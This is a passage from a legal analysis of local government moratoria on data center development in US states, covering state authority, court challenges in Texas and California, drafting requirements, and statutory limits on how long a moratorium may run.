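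In *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (1975), the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled that the county lacked the power to temporarily freeze site plans. A state commission had recommended reversing Dillon's Rule for cities and some counties, but Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, had rejected the idea. The planning statutes required officials to act promptly on plats and site plans. They expressly allowed temporary zoning for newly annexed land but not a temporary halt to site plans, and the court thought the omission significant. It left any change in the balance between property owners and the public to the legislature.

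The court struck down only the freeze on site plans and subdivision plats. It assumed, without deciding, that the freeze on rezonings and special permits was valid, because nobody had contested it. Lawyers often describe the decision as broader than it was. Bean Kinney, a Virginia law firm, writes that the court held zoning moratoria illegal, and Bommarito lists Virginia beside Pennsylvania as a state that categorically prohibits them.

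A Virginia county could therefore try to pause rezonings and special exceptions for data centers while continuing to process site plans, but it would be taking a considerable risk. *The Albemarle County Land Use Law Handbook* (Kamptner, 2022) cites decisions as late as 2019 that still apply Dillon's Rule in Virginia. The court that decided the Fairfax case also struck down Greene County's interim zoning as arbitrary two years later.

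Loudoun County, Virginia, concluded that it could not impose a blanket moratorium. It instead amended its permanent zoning rules to require a special exception for a new data center, in place of by-right approval. Virginia developers can enforce by-right approval by asking a court for mandamus, an order compelling officials to approve a site plan that meets the written requirements.

The amendment took more than a year, according to Bommarito. Without a moratorium, the county had no general way to stop developers from filing under the old rules during that time.

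### Hill County, Texas

Unlike Loudoun, Hill County, Texas, had no zoning to amend. According to the *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) filed by the developer RCM Hill, County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's top official, had told the company in a signed letter that the county had no zoning plan and did not require building permits. RCM Hill had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on Project Aquila, a proposed 1,235-megawatt data center, and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres of unincorporated land for over $80 million.

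The commissioners adopted their pause 3 to 2 on May 12, 2026. It covered new power plants and large battery storage as well as data centers. Supporters wanted time to study water, electricity, emergency services and infrastructure. The county attorney, David Holmes, had told the commissioners that they could revise the text however they wanted, but that he did not believe they had the authority to adopt a moratorium. Brassell also called the proposal illegal, but voted for it.

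The pause threatened Project Aquila's place in a planning process run by ERCOT, the operator of most of Texas's power grid. To stay eligible, RCM Hill had to attest by July 10 that it held every discretionary approval it needed from local government, or that it needed none. Brassell's letter had allowed it to say that it needed none. RCM Hill argued that the moratorium had created a discretionary approval by letting developers request a waiver, and that missing the deadline would delay the project by a year or more. It demanded a repeal the day after the vote and filed its $100 million suit in federal court on May 27.

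The complaint included constitutional claims, including one that the county had taken the plaintiff's property without compensation. But K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), a law firm alert for companies in the industry, suggested that the lack of county authority was perhaps the strongest ground for a challenge in Texas. Texas counties have no general police power. RCM Hill cited Texas Supreme Court decisions under which an implied power must be indispensable, not just convenient.

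The Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) considered a proposed moratorium on solar farms in Franklin County and found no statute that specifically authorized one. The county had cited its power over roads, but that covers only the use of roads. It had also cited its power to "enforce" public health laws, but a county cannot use that power to make a new law. The opinion addressed only the statutes that the county had put forward, and such opinions do not bind judges. Still, it was a clear warning, and Hill County had no obvious way to avoid the same problem.

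The commissioners repealed the moratorium on June 4, 23 days after its adoption and eight days after the suit, saying they wanted to protect taxpayers from liability. Goldenstein and WilmerHale both incorrectly put the repeal two weeks after adoption. The checklist that replaced the moratorium requires developers to report expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and to notify nearby residents and local media, according to KERA News. Brassell said the checklist rests on various state statutes. It should give residents earlier warning of a project, but requiring disclosure does not by itself let the county refuse one.

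Brassell told KXXV, a local television station, that the $100,000 for RCM Hill's legal fees would come from a contingency fund and that no county services would suffer. He said the case felt like a loss "in many ways" but had revealed projects the county had not known about. He had earlier claimed that some of the less honest developers left during the pause. The county might have learned about the projects for less money by adopting its disclosure policy first.

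A resident told KXXV that Hill County should have copied the pause on new green energy projects that Van Zandt County, also in Texas, adopted in February. Better drafting would probably not have helped, because Holmes objected that the county lacked the power to impose a moratorium, and only the state can grant that power.

After rejecting a second proposed moratorium in February 2026, Hood County's commissioners asked the Texas attorney general whether they had the authority to adopt one, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium, seeks attorney general's opinion* (2026). A notice from the Texas Secretary of State records a similar request from Delta County about energy and data facilities. No answer to either request is known. The legislature clarified how cities may adopt moratoria in House Bill 2559, but KERA News (2026) reported that state law might still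 prevent Hood County from adopting one. Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state has always viewed its counties as "rural toddlers" who can't be trusted with full powers.

### Powers that legislatures have taken away

New Jersey's land use law forbids moratoria on development applications, with two narrow exceptions. The one more relevant to data centers requires a "clear imminent danger to the health" of residents, which a qualified health professional must certify in writing. A town would struggle to prove that an unbuilt data center poses such a danger. The other exception is for ordinances that control the timing of a town's growth.

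New Jersey's law against development moratoria, which was meant to protect developers from delay, may help explain why so many towns there have adopted outright bans. A council that cannot pause development must either keep its old rules or change them permanently, and a ban is the simplest permanent change to write. The law also gives landowners a right to develop free from an illegal moratorium. If a council passes a "ban" but says publicly that it will reconsider in a year, a developer would have good reason to claim that the measure is really a moratorium.

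West Virginia went further for data centers. Its Power Generation and Consumption Act, which took effect in July 2025, blocks local ordinances that "limit, in any way" the creation, construction, expansion or operation of a high-impact data center project. According to Bommarito, the law displaces local zoning, building permits, inspections, and noise and lighting rules, although projects must still follow the state building code. It applies only to projects the state has certified, so counties can presumably still use whatever powers they have over other data centers.

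The act removed local rules without creating comprehensive state standards for noise, water or environmental effects. Residents and local officials objected, and by late 2025 some legislators planned to introduce bills to restore local control. As of April 2026, Bommarito had found no other state with such a sweeping law on data centers. New Hampshire was considering a milder limit on local control, according to Columbia Law School.

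Laws about cryptocurrency mining may also affect data center moratoria. Arkansas, Montana, Oklahoma, Utah and Arizona have restricted local regulation of mining, which uses facilities much like data centers. These laws typically forbid rules that single out mining from other data centers, and they prevent bans on mining in industrial zones. A town in one of these states would face less legal risk if its moratorium treated all data centers alike, but a moratorium that kept miners out of an industrial zone might still be illegal. Arkansas partly restored local authority in 2024 after complaints about noise, but a federal court then blocked the changes.

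## What a valid moratorium must contain

A local government with the power to adopt a moratorium can still lose in court over how it wrote or passed the measure. Columbia Law School finds that state rules nearly always require a planning reason, a fixed end date, a scope that does not discriminate and a valid public purpose. No state appeared to have written special requirements for data center moratoria.

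### Written findings

Findings are the statements, usually "whereas" clauses, in which a council records why it is acting. Bommarito writes that courts treat them as the main evidence of a moratorium's purpose. Reasons a town's lawyer first gives after a developer sues carry less weight.

North Carolina has the most detailed rule. Its statute, G.S. 160D-107, requires a moratorium ordinance to include four statements:

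1. the problems that make the moratorium necessary, and the alternatives the government considered
2. the approvals it is suspending, and how suspending them addresses those problems
3. the date the moratorium ends, and why it needs to last that long
4. what the government will do in the meantime

The part about alternatives is probably the hardest to write honestly, because a council has to explain why it couldn't amend its code or attach conditions to permits instead. ECO TIP West, a developer suing Chatham County, North Carolina, alleges that the county rushed its ordinance, left out required findings and failed to consider alternatives, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The complaint about alternatives looks more promising than the broader one about findings, because the county did set an end date and give as its reason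 that its zoning ordinance did not define data processing and related uses.

Ypsilanti, Michigan, gave much less explanation when it adopted an emergency ordinance on March 3, 2026. The city stopped issuing data center permits for 60 days, finding that its staff needed "additional time to study the issues". Measured against North Carolina's standard, the city identified no problem, no alternative and no particular task. DeKalb County, Georgia, named particular harms, such as generator emissions, and said it would consider revising its code. A judge can assess whether a pause would help with generator emissions more easily than whether it would help with unspecified "issues".

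Michigan does not impose North Carolina's list, and a 60-day pause may well end before a judge hears a challenge to it, so Ypsilanti took only a small risk. Relying on the same sentence for a year-long extension would be riskier.

### Imperial County, California

California Government Code section 65858 lets a county adopt an interim ordinance as an urgency measure without following the usual zoning procedures. The county must pass it by a four-fifths vote and make two findings: that the health, safety or welfare of its residents faces a "current and immediate threat", and that approving more permits "would result in that threat". In August 2026 a judge struck down Imperial County's data center freeze because the supervisors had not made these findings properly.

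Imperial County, a desert farming county that depends on the Colorado River, had allowed data centers by right on industrial land since 2017. Sebastian Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, wants to build a 330-megawatt data center of about 950,000 square feet there, near a residential neighborhood. The project could use more power than the entire county did in 2024 and about 750,000 gallons of water a day, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026).

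On June 16, 2026, all five supervisors voted for a 45-day freeze. On July 14, they unanimously extended it to a year, according to the local news site inewsource (2026). Staff could keep processing applications during the freeze but could not approve them.

Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, sued on June 22. In its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* (2026), the company argues that public opposition is not a threat. The supervisors had written that the county was "aware of concerns" about data centers near homes and schools, which in the company's view showed only that they had heard complaints. They had also written that new permits "may result" in projects that conflict with rules still under study, although the statute requires "would".

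The petition adds that the county allows 225 other industrial uses, including asphalt and cement plants, up to a residential property line. Rucci's building would stand 191 feet from the nearest such line. The comparison makes it harder to believe that the supervisors were worried only about distance from homes. They may still have had other concerns, such as the building's 330-megawatt power demand, which an asphalt plant would not have.

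At the hearing on July 28, Rucci told the court, "There's no harm identified." Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026) recounts the exchange that followed. The county's attorney, Nathan George, replied that the development itself was the threat and compared the situation to a tornado warning. Judge Jeffrey Jones pressed him to name a real and immediate risk to residents, and suggested that public worry alone might not be enough. George answered that the freeze was meant to find the harms and ways to reduce them. That would be a good answer in most states, but it nearly conceded the case in California, where a county must identify the threat before it acts.

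Jones ruled for the company on August 21. He held in Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026) that the June ordinance showed only a possible conflict with future regulations, not that approvals would threaten health, safety or welfare. The supervisors' facts also did not describe an emergency, because they mentioned "adverse effects" without identifying any.

When the supervisors extended the freeze in July, they changed "may" to "would" in their findings and added that permits were imminent. Jones accepted both points, but the findings still referred only to "concerns" and "potential harms", so the extension failed too.

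Jones relied on a 2019 appeals court decision about charter schools in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles. The city had cited inquiries from applicants and its need to consider new rules, but the court held that these did not amount to a current and immediate threat. Jones distinguished a 1997 case in which Sutter County had successfully defended its findings. Development agreements there were about to take effect, and the county had explained that they could radically change its character before voters could act.

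Imperial County could have met this standard fairly easily. Jones wrote that if the supervisors had stated facts showing how the approvals would threaten residents, he would not have reweighed those facts or decided whether they were true. One opponent of the project had already pointed to the valley's high childhood asthma rates, and the plans included 20 backup generators. A finding that connected generator exhaust to asthma might have saved the freeze.

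Jones ordered the county to set aside both ordinances but declined to dictate how it should process the company's applications. He did not decide whether the freeze had improperly targeted one project. Other judges need not follow his trial court decision, but the Huntington Park decision binds trial courts throughout California.

Imperial County (2026) announced on August 31 that its staff were drafting a new moratorium to address the problems the court had identified. The supervisors voted on October 6 to reinstate the moratorium (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). There is no known ruling on the new version.

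A ruling in another case may complicate the county's defense of the moratorium. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reported that Judge L. Brooks Anderholt found county officials had illegally shielded Rucci's project from state environmental review. The review could give the supervisors the facts about harm that they lacked. But the project cannot go ahead until the review is done, so it is now harder to call its approval an immediate threat. The July ordinance referred to several pending applications, which would help the county show such a threat, although Rucci's company maintains that it has the only one.

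### Notice and a public hearing

Most states require a council to publish notice 10 to 30 days before a hearing on a moratorium, according to Bommarito. The hearing lets landowners object before they temporarily lose the use of their land, and it gives the council evidence for its findings. A court may void a moratorium adopted without proper notice, even years later, because the lack of notice can violate the landowners' constitutional right to due process.

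Advance notice of a moratorium gives developers a chance to file applications before the vote. Some states therefore let a council adopt a moratorium first and hold the hearing within 60 days. California waives the ordinary notice for an urgency ordinance. Imperial County put its first freeze on the agenda on a Friday evening and adopted it the following Tuesday, then held a public hearing before the July extension. In Ohio, a supermajority can pass an emergency ordinance without the usual three readings, as Norton and Lordstown did. Councils elsewhere should confirm that state law allows such a shortcut before using one.

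Some towns try to avoid zoning procedure by calling the moratorium a general police power ordinance, which regulates an activity instead of the use of land and has lighter procedural requirements. But a pause on data center permits looks very much like land use regulation, and a court that sees it that way may strike it down because the town skipped the planning commission's review or the zoning hearing. A town with time to follow the zoning procedure would be safer doing so.

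### Ordinance or resolution

Courts in several states require a council to adopt a moratorium by ordinance. An ordinance is a local law, while a resolution or motion is a simpler vote that a council can often pass at one meeting. The courts reason that suspending zoning changes a law, so the council has to use the same form it used to make that law.

South Carolina's Court of Appeals applied this rule in *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney* (1993), when it struck down a moratorium on building permits that the city council had adopted by motion. Georgia's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems* (2001). It held that a temporary moratorium is not "final legislative action", so a council need not adopt it by ordinance. DeKalb County could therefore act by resolution, but a South Carolina county that copied DeKalb's text and procedure would risk having its moratorium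 struck down on procedural grounds, regardless of its findings.

Both courts have a point, since a moratorium leaves the old zoning on the books but stops landowners from using it. Michigan's courts have taken the stricter view in general terms, holding that a council needs an action of "equal dignity" to amend or repeal an ordinance. Ypsilanti's ordinance had thin findings but took the right form. A council that isn't sure which rule its state follows should adopt an ordinance, because a court is unlikely to reject a moratorium for being too formal.

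### Missing definitions and exemptions

Many moratoria omit provisions that a careful lawyer would have included. Bommarito examined 348 texts, about 83 percent on data centers and the rest on uses such as solar farms and battery storage.

| What the text lacks | Share of 348 texts | Likely effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| Any exemption | 77.3% | Helps owners who already have permits or have spent heavily |
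| A definition of the use | 58.9% | Matters mainly for small or unusual facilities |
| A stated intent to study | 35.1% | Makes good faith harder to show |
| Any findings | 24.7% | Can void the measure where a statute requires findings |

These figures probably make the drafting look worse than it is. Some of the texts are minutes or motions, which may summarize a fuller document. As Bommarito widened the sample from 98 texts to 348 and included more minutes and motions, the share of texts without findings rose from 14.3 to 24.7 percent. A town's zoning code may also already define data centers.

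The figures also don't measure the quality of the clauses. Imperial County's June ordinance had a long definition, an instruction to staff to study new rules, and fifteen findings, but it failed because none of the findings identified a harm.

#### Definitions

A moratorium needs to define "data center" so that staff and developers know what it covers. Without a definition, a developer may argue that its building is a "server farm" or a "colocation center", where several companies rent space for their own servers, rather than a data center. That argument could work for a cryptocurrency mine or a telephone company's equipment building, but it would do little for a 300-megawatt campus, which is a data center by any ordinary meaning. The missing definitions are therefore less dangerous than a reader might conclude from the 58.9 percent figure.

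A definition can also be too broad. DeKalb County's covers any "physical room, building, or facility" that houses equipment for storing and managing data, which could include a hospital's server room. Lordstown exempts server rooms up to 500 square feet. Madison, Wisconsin, set its threshold at 10,000 square feet, and Clay County, North Carolina, set its at 2 megawatts. Norton and Jerome Township in Ohio use a federal industry code instead, which is precise but could change when the government revises its list.

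A council that uses a threshold should record why it chose the number. Mendocino County, California, extended its moratorium in October 2026 with a 3-megawatt exception. The county had worked out the threshold over lunch, and Supervisor Maureen Mulheren, who voted no, called it "not fully developed" (Coryell, 2026, *Mendocino County supervisors extend data center moratorium to 2028*). A developer planning a 4-megawatt building could cite her remark to challenge the threshold.

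#### Exemptions

Bommarito advises councils to exempt data centers that already operate, projects with approved permits, and applications that were substantially complete before the moratorium. Only 5.7 percent of the texts expressly protect existing operations. The omission is often harmless, because most moratoria stop only new approvals and state law may protect a developer with a permit regardless of the ordinance. It is more serious when a council tries to stop projects it has already approved, because their owners have the strongest claims for compensation. Imperial County's ordinance refers to "the exemptions set forth below" but lists none, except perhaps its permission to keep processing applications.

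Some councils add a hardship waiver. The board of Howell Township, Michigan, could grant one if it found no effect on health or safety. New Orleans set up a more detailed process, with a $1,000 filing fee, six standards for deciding an appeal and a 120-day timeline. Without standards, a board may treat similar developers differently.

A waiver can also give opponents an argument against the moratorium. In Hill County, Texas, RCM Hill argued that the option to request a waiver amounted to a new discretionary approval. A council could reduce that risk by exempting a clearly defined class of projects instead of asking each developer to apply for relief.

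### Studying in good faith

Even with a well-drafted ordinance, a town must carry out the study it promised. In the leading case, *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that a town could halt development while it planned, but only if it acted in good faith and for a limited time. The court also required the town to "proceed promptly" with its study and adopt new rules "expeditiously" once the study was done. Without that duty, a council could effectively ban development by announcing a study and never starting it.

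Under this test, a developer can cite what officials said and did as well as what they wrote. In Imperial County, for example, Supervisor Jesus Eduardo Escobar said four weeks before the freeze that he wanted to put "the data center at this specific location to rest", according to the company's petition. He was talking about an earlier approval, not the moratorium, and Jones did not need to consider the remark. A court applying *Almquist* might find it more relevant, because a town that has already decided to stop one project has little reason to study the subject.

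The best defense of a moratorium is a dated record of the work done under it. Bommarito recommends that councils set milestones, assign tasks to named staff when they adopt a moratorium, and start drafting the replacement rules by its midpoint. California requires the local government to report in writing, ten days before an interim ordinance expires, on what it has done about the problem. For a small township, the minutes of a few planning commission meetings and a draft ordinance might be enough.

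Harvey County, Kansas, would find it harder to show urgency. In January 2026 it adopted a moratorium that runs through the end of 2028, but its resolution commits the county only to review its rules and "potentially adopt" new ones. A developer could reasonably question whether that work requires almost three years.

Pima County, Arizona, tied its pause to specific work. On September 22, 2026, the supervisors voted 3–2 to halt new data centers outside city limits for 120 days, according to De Leon (2026), in *Pima County halts new data centers for 120 days*. They had already scheduled a zoning amendment for December 15, about five weeks before the pause would end if it ran from the vote. The health department had prepared a framework for assessing data centers' effects on public health, and the county wanted time to include it in the new zoning rules. Opponents can point out that the supervisors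 first ordered the amendment in September 2025, a year before they voted for the pause.

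## How long a moratorium can run

Some state legislatures have set a maximum term for moratoria, usually with rules for extending it. In other states, a moratorium may last for a reasonable time, and a judge decides what was reasonable if a developer sues. Without a fixed term, neither the town nor the developer can be sure when the pause must end, and it may expire before a court rules.

North Carolina's moratorium statute sets no maximum length, so a judge may still have to decide whether a council's reasons justify the length it chose.

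### Terms set by statute

The table shows the limits in nine states. The last column applies them to a moratorium adopted and effective on January 1, 2027, assuming the local government uses every available extension.

| State | First term | Extensions | Maximum | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island (emergency) | 120 days | None | 120 days | May 1, 2027 |
| Rhode Island (after a new comprehensive plan) | Up to 12 months from the plan's adoption | One, up to 90 days | About 15 months | March 31, 2028, if the plan is also dated January 1, 2027 |
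| New Hampshire | 12 months | None listed | 12 months | January 1, 2028 |
| Wisconsin | 12 months | One, up to 6 months | 18 months | July 1, 2028 |
| California | 45 days | 10 months and 15 days, then 1 year | 2 years | End of December 2028 |
| Oregon (shortage of public facilities) | 6 months from the adoption of a correction program | Three, up to 6 months each | About 26 months | Early March 2029 |
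| Oregon (other compelling need, urban land) | 120 days | Up to 6 months each | No clear cap | None certain |
| Minnesota (cities) | 1 year | Only on listed grounds | Generally 30 months | July 1, 2029 |
| Vermont | 2 years | The town can re-enact it | No cap | None |
| Maine | 180 days | 180 days each | No cap | None |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | 6 months each | No cap | None |

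Rhode Island's two rows cover different kinds of moratorium. Under the Rhode Island Legislature's *Compliance and implementation*, part of the state's planning law, a town may limit permits for up to 120 days in a "dire emergency" that its planners could not reasonably have foreseen. This period cannot be extended. A town that has just adopted a comprehensive plan may instead impose a single moratorium during the following 12 months, while it changes its zoning to match the plan. It can add up to 90 days to this second kind of moratorium if the hearing on the new zoning has begun and a state official approves.

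A data center proposal is hardly a dire emergency, and most towns do not have a plan less than a year old. Many Rhode Island towns may therefore be unable to pause data centers completely. They can still limit the number of permits they issue if the limit fits their plan and a rational assessment of how much growth they can sustain.

Under the Wisconsin Legislature's text of July 2026, a moratorium can run for up to 18 months, but only for as long as the municipality needs to address the problem. That limit applies even within the first 12 months, and the ordinance must explain how the council chose the length. The moratorium also covers only rezonings and divisions of land, so a developer that already owns a single lot with the right zoning could still apply for a building permit while it is in effect. The city would need some other legal authority to stop that permit.

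#### California

A California moratorium can reach the two-year limit through an initial 45 days and two extensions. The initial moratorium and each extension require a four-fifths vote, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute, current to January 2026. A council that gives notice and holds a hearing before its first vote can instead pass a single extension of 22 months and 15 days, for the same total.

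Each extension also needs its own finding of a current and immediate threat. Huntington Park had extended its ordinance before a court rejected it in 2019, according to *Mere Inquiries About Potential Land Uses Is Insufficient to Support an Emergency* (2019), a note on the case by the law firm Abbott & Kindermann.

A California county can't get another two years by letting its moratorium expire and passing it again, because any new interim ordinance must respond to a different event or set of circumstances. This rule could be used to challenge Imperial County, whose supervisors voted in October 2026 to reinstate a freeze that a judge had ordered them to set aside. The developer could argue that the circumstances are the same as in June, when the county first acted. If the June ordinance counts, the county may have no power to adopt a replacement. The county could answer that an annulled ordinance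 never used up any of the two years, and it seems to have the better argument, since the statute restricts new ordinances after an earlier one terminates and does not mention annulment.

#### Minnesota

The Minnesota Legislature's *Planning, Zoning* chapter allows a city to extend a moratorium if a legally required step, such as a review by a state or regional agency, is unfinished 30 days before the moratorium expires. The extension can last until 120 days after that step is complete, up to a limit of 18 extra months. A city that had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the moratorium can have up to one more year. Cities can't extend a moratorium just because their staff need more time. The Legislature's *Interim Zoning* section allows counties a one-year moratorium and a one-year renewal.

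The city rule will soon matter in Eagan, whose pause expires on February 17, 2027. State law requires cities in the Twin Cities area to review and update their comprehensive plans, so Eagan presumably can't use the exception for cities without one. An unfinished staff study would not justify an extension, but a plan amendment awaiting a regional agency's approval might. To extend the pause, the council would have to hold a hearing between January 18 and February 2.

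#### Oregon

In Oregon, how long a moratorium can last depends on the reason for it. If a city shows that new development would exceed the capacity of its public facilities, it has 60 days to adopt a program to correct the shortage. The moratorium can then last six months from the program's adoption, with up to three extensions. A city with any other reason must show a "compelling need", and on urban land its moratorium can last only 120 days unless it justifies an extension.

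Oregon law is unclear on whether the limit of three extensions also applies to moratoria based on compelling need. The wording covers any "moratorium", but it appears in the section on facility shortages. If the limit applies, a moratorium based on compelling need can last at most about 22 months on urban land. The 120-day limit does not apply to rural land, although a county must have a work plan and a schedule for a moratorium there.

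Hillsboro, a technology hub outside Portland, approved Oregon's first data center moratorium on July 27, 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). If the city relied on compelling need and the moratorium took effect that day, it would have expired in late November unless extended.

#### States that allow repeated renewal

Washington's limit is mostly procedural. A local government can impose a moratorium for six months, or for up to a year if it has a work plan for the studies, according to FindLaw's *Moratoria, interim zoning controls*, which gives the statute's text as of January 2025. It can then renew the moratorium for six months at a time, and the statute doesn't cap the number of renewals. The government must hold a public hearing before each renewal, according to MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for the state's local governments, and the statute also requires findings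 of fact. A county that adopted a six-month pause on January 1, 2027 would need three renewals to reach January 2029, by which time California's limit would have ended a similar pause.

Maine allows a moratorium to run for 180 days at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. Before each extension, the *Maine Revised Statutes* require the town to find that the problem still exists and that the town is making reasonable progress on it. In places governed by a town meeting, the select board can extend the moratorium after notice and a hearing, without waiting for another town meeting.

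The figures for New Hampshire and Vermont come from Bommarito. The New Hampshire General Court's *Temporary Moratoria and Limitations on Building Permits and the Approval of Subdivisions* requires a moratorium to have a "definite term". Under an earlier version of the law, a court in 2006 upheld the town of Weare's one-year halt on larger subdivisions, according to the New Hampshire Municipal Association's *Interim Growth Management Ordinance Held Valid* (2006).

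#### Utah and Indiana

Bommarito counts Utah among the states with some provision for interim zoning but lists no term for it, so the table omits Utah.

Indiana's 2025 statute limits a moratorium to one year and bars renewal, but it probably doesn't cover data centers. According to Bommarito's comparison of state laws, it applies only to projects that generate electricity. If so, a county could use it to pause a gas plant that a developer wants to build for a data center, but not the data center itself. The ban on renewal also wouldn't bind a county that had paused data centers under some other power. A developer could still cite the statute as evidence that Indiana's legislature considers a year long enough.

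### How courts judge length without a statute

Bommarito finds that in states without a fixed term, judges consider a moratorium's length together with its purpose, its scope and the government's good faith. A year-long pause on very large data centers could therefore be easier to defend than a six-month freeze on all building permits. He says courts most commonly uphold moratoria of six months to one year. *Chapter 23 Land Use Moratoria* quotes a U.S. Supreme Court remark that pauses of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", although the court did not make a year the limit.

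Montgomery County, Maryland, has an 18-month pause that applies only to large data centers. S&P Global reported that council members wanted time for state and county studies, and that one of them, Evan Glass, cited effects on the Potomac River and electricity rates. Those reasons make the six months beyond a year plausible, because the county can't fully control when the state finishes its work. The pause will be harder to defend if the studies arrive early and the council still waits for the full term.

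#### Michigan

Michigan's appellate courts have not upheld a moratorium longer than six months, according to lawyers and commentators whom Bommarito cites. He treats six months as a practical ceiling, which is weaker than a rule because the courts have not necessarily rejected a longer moratorium. They may have seen few cases, since a developer has little reason to spend years appealing a moratorium that will expire before the appeal is decided.

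The available precedent in Michigan favors short pauses. In 1977 the state's Court of Appeals found it "not legally offensive" for Harrison Township to declare a "brief moratorium" on sewer connections. That decision gives little support for a two-year pause. National Law Review's *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (2026), an article promoting the law firm Varnum's work for developers, adds that Michigan law restricts a municipality's authority to extend a moratorium as well as to adopt one.

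The longest moratorium that Michigan's appellate courts are reported to have accepted lasted six months. Many moratoria around the country run for a year, so a Michigan township that copies one from another state may adopt a term twice as long. Howell Township's six-month moratorium was safer. A township that expects to need more time would benefit from having draft rules ready before the sixth month ends, so it can explain an extension by pointing to the work still left.

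#### New York

Some New York communities have barred data center permits for three years, according to Cuddy & Feder. The state has no fixed limit on how long a moratorium can run. The two older decisions that struck down long moratoria involved delays of about four years in Gardiner and more than five in Stanford. Towns can point out that three years is shorter than both, but the decisions did not establish that any shorter moratorium is reasonable, so a New York judge could reject a three-year one without departing from either.

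How a town reaches three years also matters. Gardiner repeatedly renewed a one-year measure, which at least gave its board a chance to reconsider each year. A council that adopts three years at the start has to predict, before studying anything, that the work will take that long. The state's own pause on large data centers gives a town one good reason to wait, because new state rules could change what the town needs to regulate. But that pause was for one year, so it doesn't justify a three-year moratorium.

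Cuddy & Feder also complain that many of the state's moratoria cover smaller data centers of a kind that has existed for decades. The firm has an interest in making that point, but a moratorium's scope does affect how long a town can justify it. A town worried about 300-megawatt campuses will struggle to explain why a small data center should also wait three years. Exempting small facilities would make a long pause more defensible without letting in the projects that prompted it.

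#### Harvey County, Kansas

Harvey County, Kansas, adopted a moratorium of nearly three years in one vote. According to Columbia Law School, it runs from January 13, 2026 to the end of 2028. That is longer than any first term in the table and longer than the total California or Wisconsin allows. Bommarito lists no statutory term for Kansas, so a court would probably have to judge whether the length was reasonable.

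A distant end date does not require commissioners to reconsider the moratorium before then, although the county can say that the moratorium is still temporary and that they are free to lift it sooner. A one-year moratorium renewed twice would have ended at almost the same time, but each renewal would have given commissioners an occasion to explain in public what they had done and what remained, and landowners an occasion to object.

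A long first term is less severe if the moratorium can end early. Bommarito recommends a clause under which a moratorium expires on its fixed date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. If a county has set a date three years away, such a clause would be strong evidence that it wants rules and not just delay.

### DeKalb County's renewals

DeKalb County, Georgia, began with a much shorter moratorium of 100 days. Columbia Law School dates the moratorium to June 25, 2025, so the original term ended in early October. The county has extended it several times. No Georgia statute limits how long a moratorium can run, so a court would have to judge whether the combined length was reasonable.

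DeKalb's first term of 100 days may have been too short to write rules on all five concerns it had named. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a meaningful chance to take part, and it cites the 180-day pause in Coweta County, also in Georgia, as a strong example. AI Now supports restrictions on data centers, and its figure has no legal force, but the recommendation suggests that DeKalb's first extension, at least, was unsurprising.

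Later extensions are harder to justify because the burden on a landowner grows with time. Property taxes, loan interest and payments to keep an option on land continue while the owner can't apply for anything. DeKalb's moratorium began in June 2025, so if it were still in force at the end of 2026, it would be 18 months old, the most that Wisconsin permits. DeKalb could exceed 18 months without breaking Georgia law, but a judge would expect better evidence than the county needed for its first 100 days.

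That evidence would have to come from what happened between the votes. If the county published draft rules, received objections and needed another extension to revise them, the renewals would look like steps in a single effort to write the rules. If it repeated its June 2025 reasons without producing anything new, a developer could fairly call the renewals one long moratorium that the county was unwilling to adopt openly.

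Calling a renewal a new moratorium may not help a local government avoid these questions. Oregon's land use board treats an ordinance as an extension if it clearly states that it extends an earlier moratorium, according to a state digest of the board's decisions. In a 2008 Portland case, the board also ruled that an extension is invalid if the city tries to amend the moratorium at the same time. An Oregon city therefore can't add more kinds of data centers to a moratorium when renewing it. Other states may be more flexible, but landowners everywhere face the same risk that a council could use a series of slightly different measures to avoid any limit on their combined length.

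### What progress a town must show

State laws differ in how much progress they require before a moratorium can be extended. Rhode Island's is among the strictest, because a town can have its extra 90 days only after the hearing on the replacement zoning has begun. Maine and Oregon require "reasonable progress" toward solving the problem. A Wisconsin council only has to determine that it needs the extension to address the problem, and Washington's law requires findings but doesn't specify any progress.

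None of these laws defines how much work is reasonable. The record that shows a good-faith study would probably also support one extension, even if the council dislikes the resulting draft rules. A town that has neither assigned the work nor scheduled a meeting probably hasn't done enough to justify one. Delays outside the town's control deserve more patience, and Minnesota makes allowance for late agency reviews. A consultant's third missed deadline is harder to excuse than the first.

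The town should also check whether the original problem still exists. A town that paused data centers because its code did not mention them has solved that problem once it adopts a definition, noise limits and setbacks. Residents' continued opposition is not a reason to extend the pause. Keeping a moratorium in place to bargain raises the same difficulty. Bommarito describes how local governments use the time to negotiate community payments and commitments on noise and water. Some of this can inform good general rules, but a town that has finished its rules is no longer planning if it keeps the moratorium to get a larger payment.

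A moratorium becomes a ban, regardless of the number of renewals, when the town has stopped working toward a decision, or has already made one and is using the moratorium to avoid defending it. Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year pause on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet with its permanent size limit, according to the AI Now Institute. A developer can challenge a permanent rule without waiting to see whether the town will renew a temporary one.

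The consequences of crossing that line depend on the state. In Michigan, a developer could argue that an endlessly renewed moratorium has the effect of totally prohibiting data centers. The state's zoning act forbids that if the developer can prove a need for them and a suitable site. New York's highest court has upheld town-wide bans on other industries, so a town there that has finished its study and wants no data centers may be safer adopting a permanent ban than renewing its moratorium again.

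## Projects already under way: vested rights and pending applications

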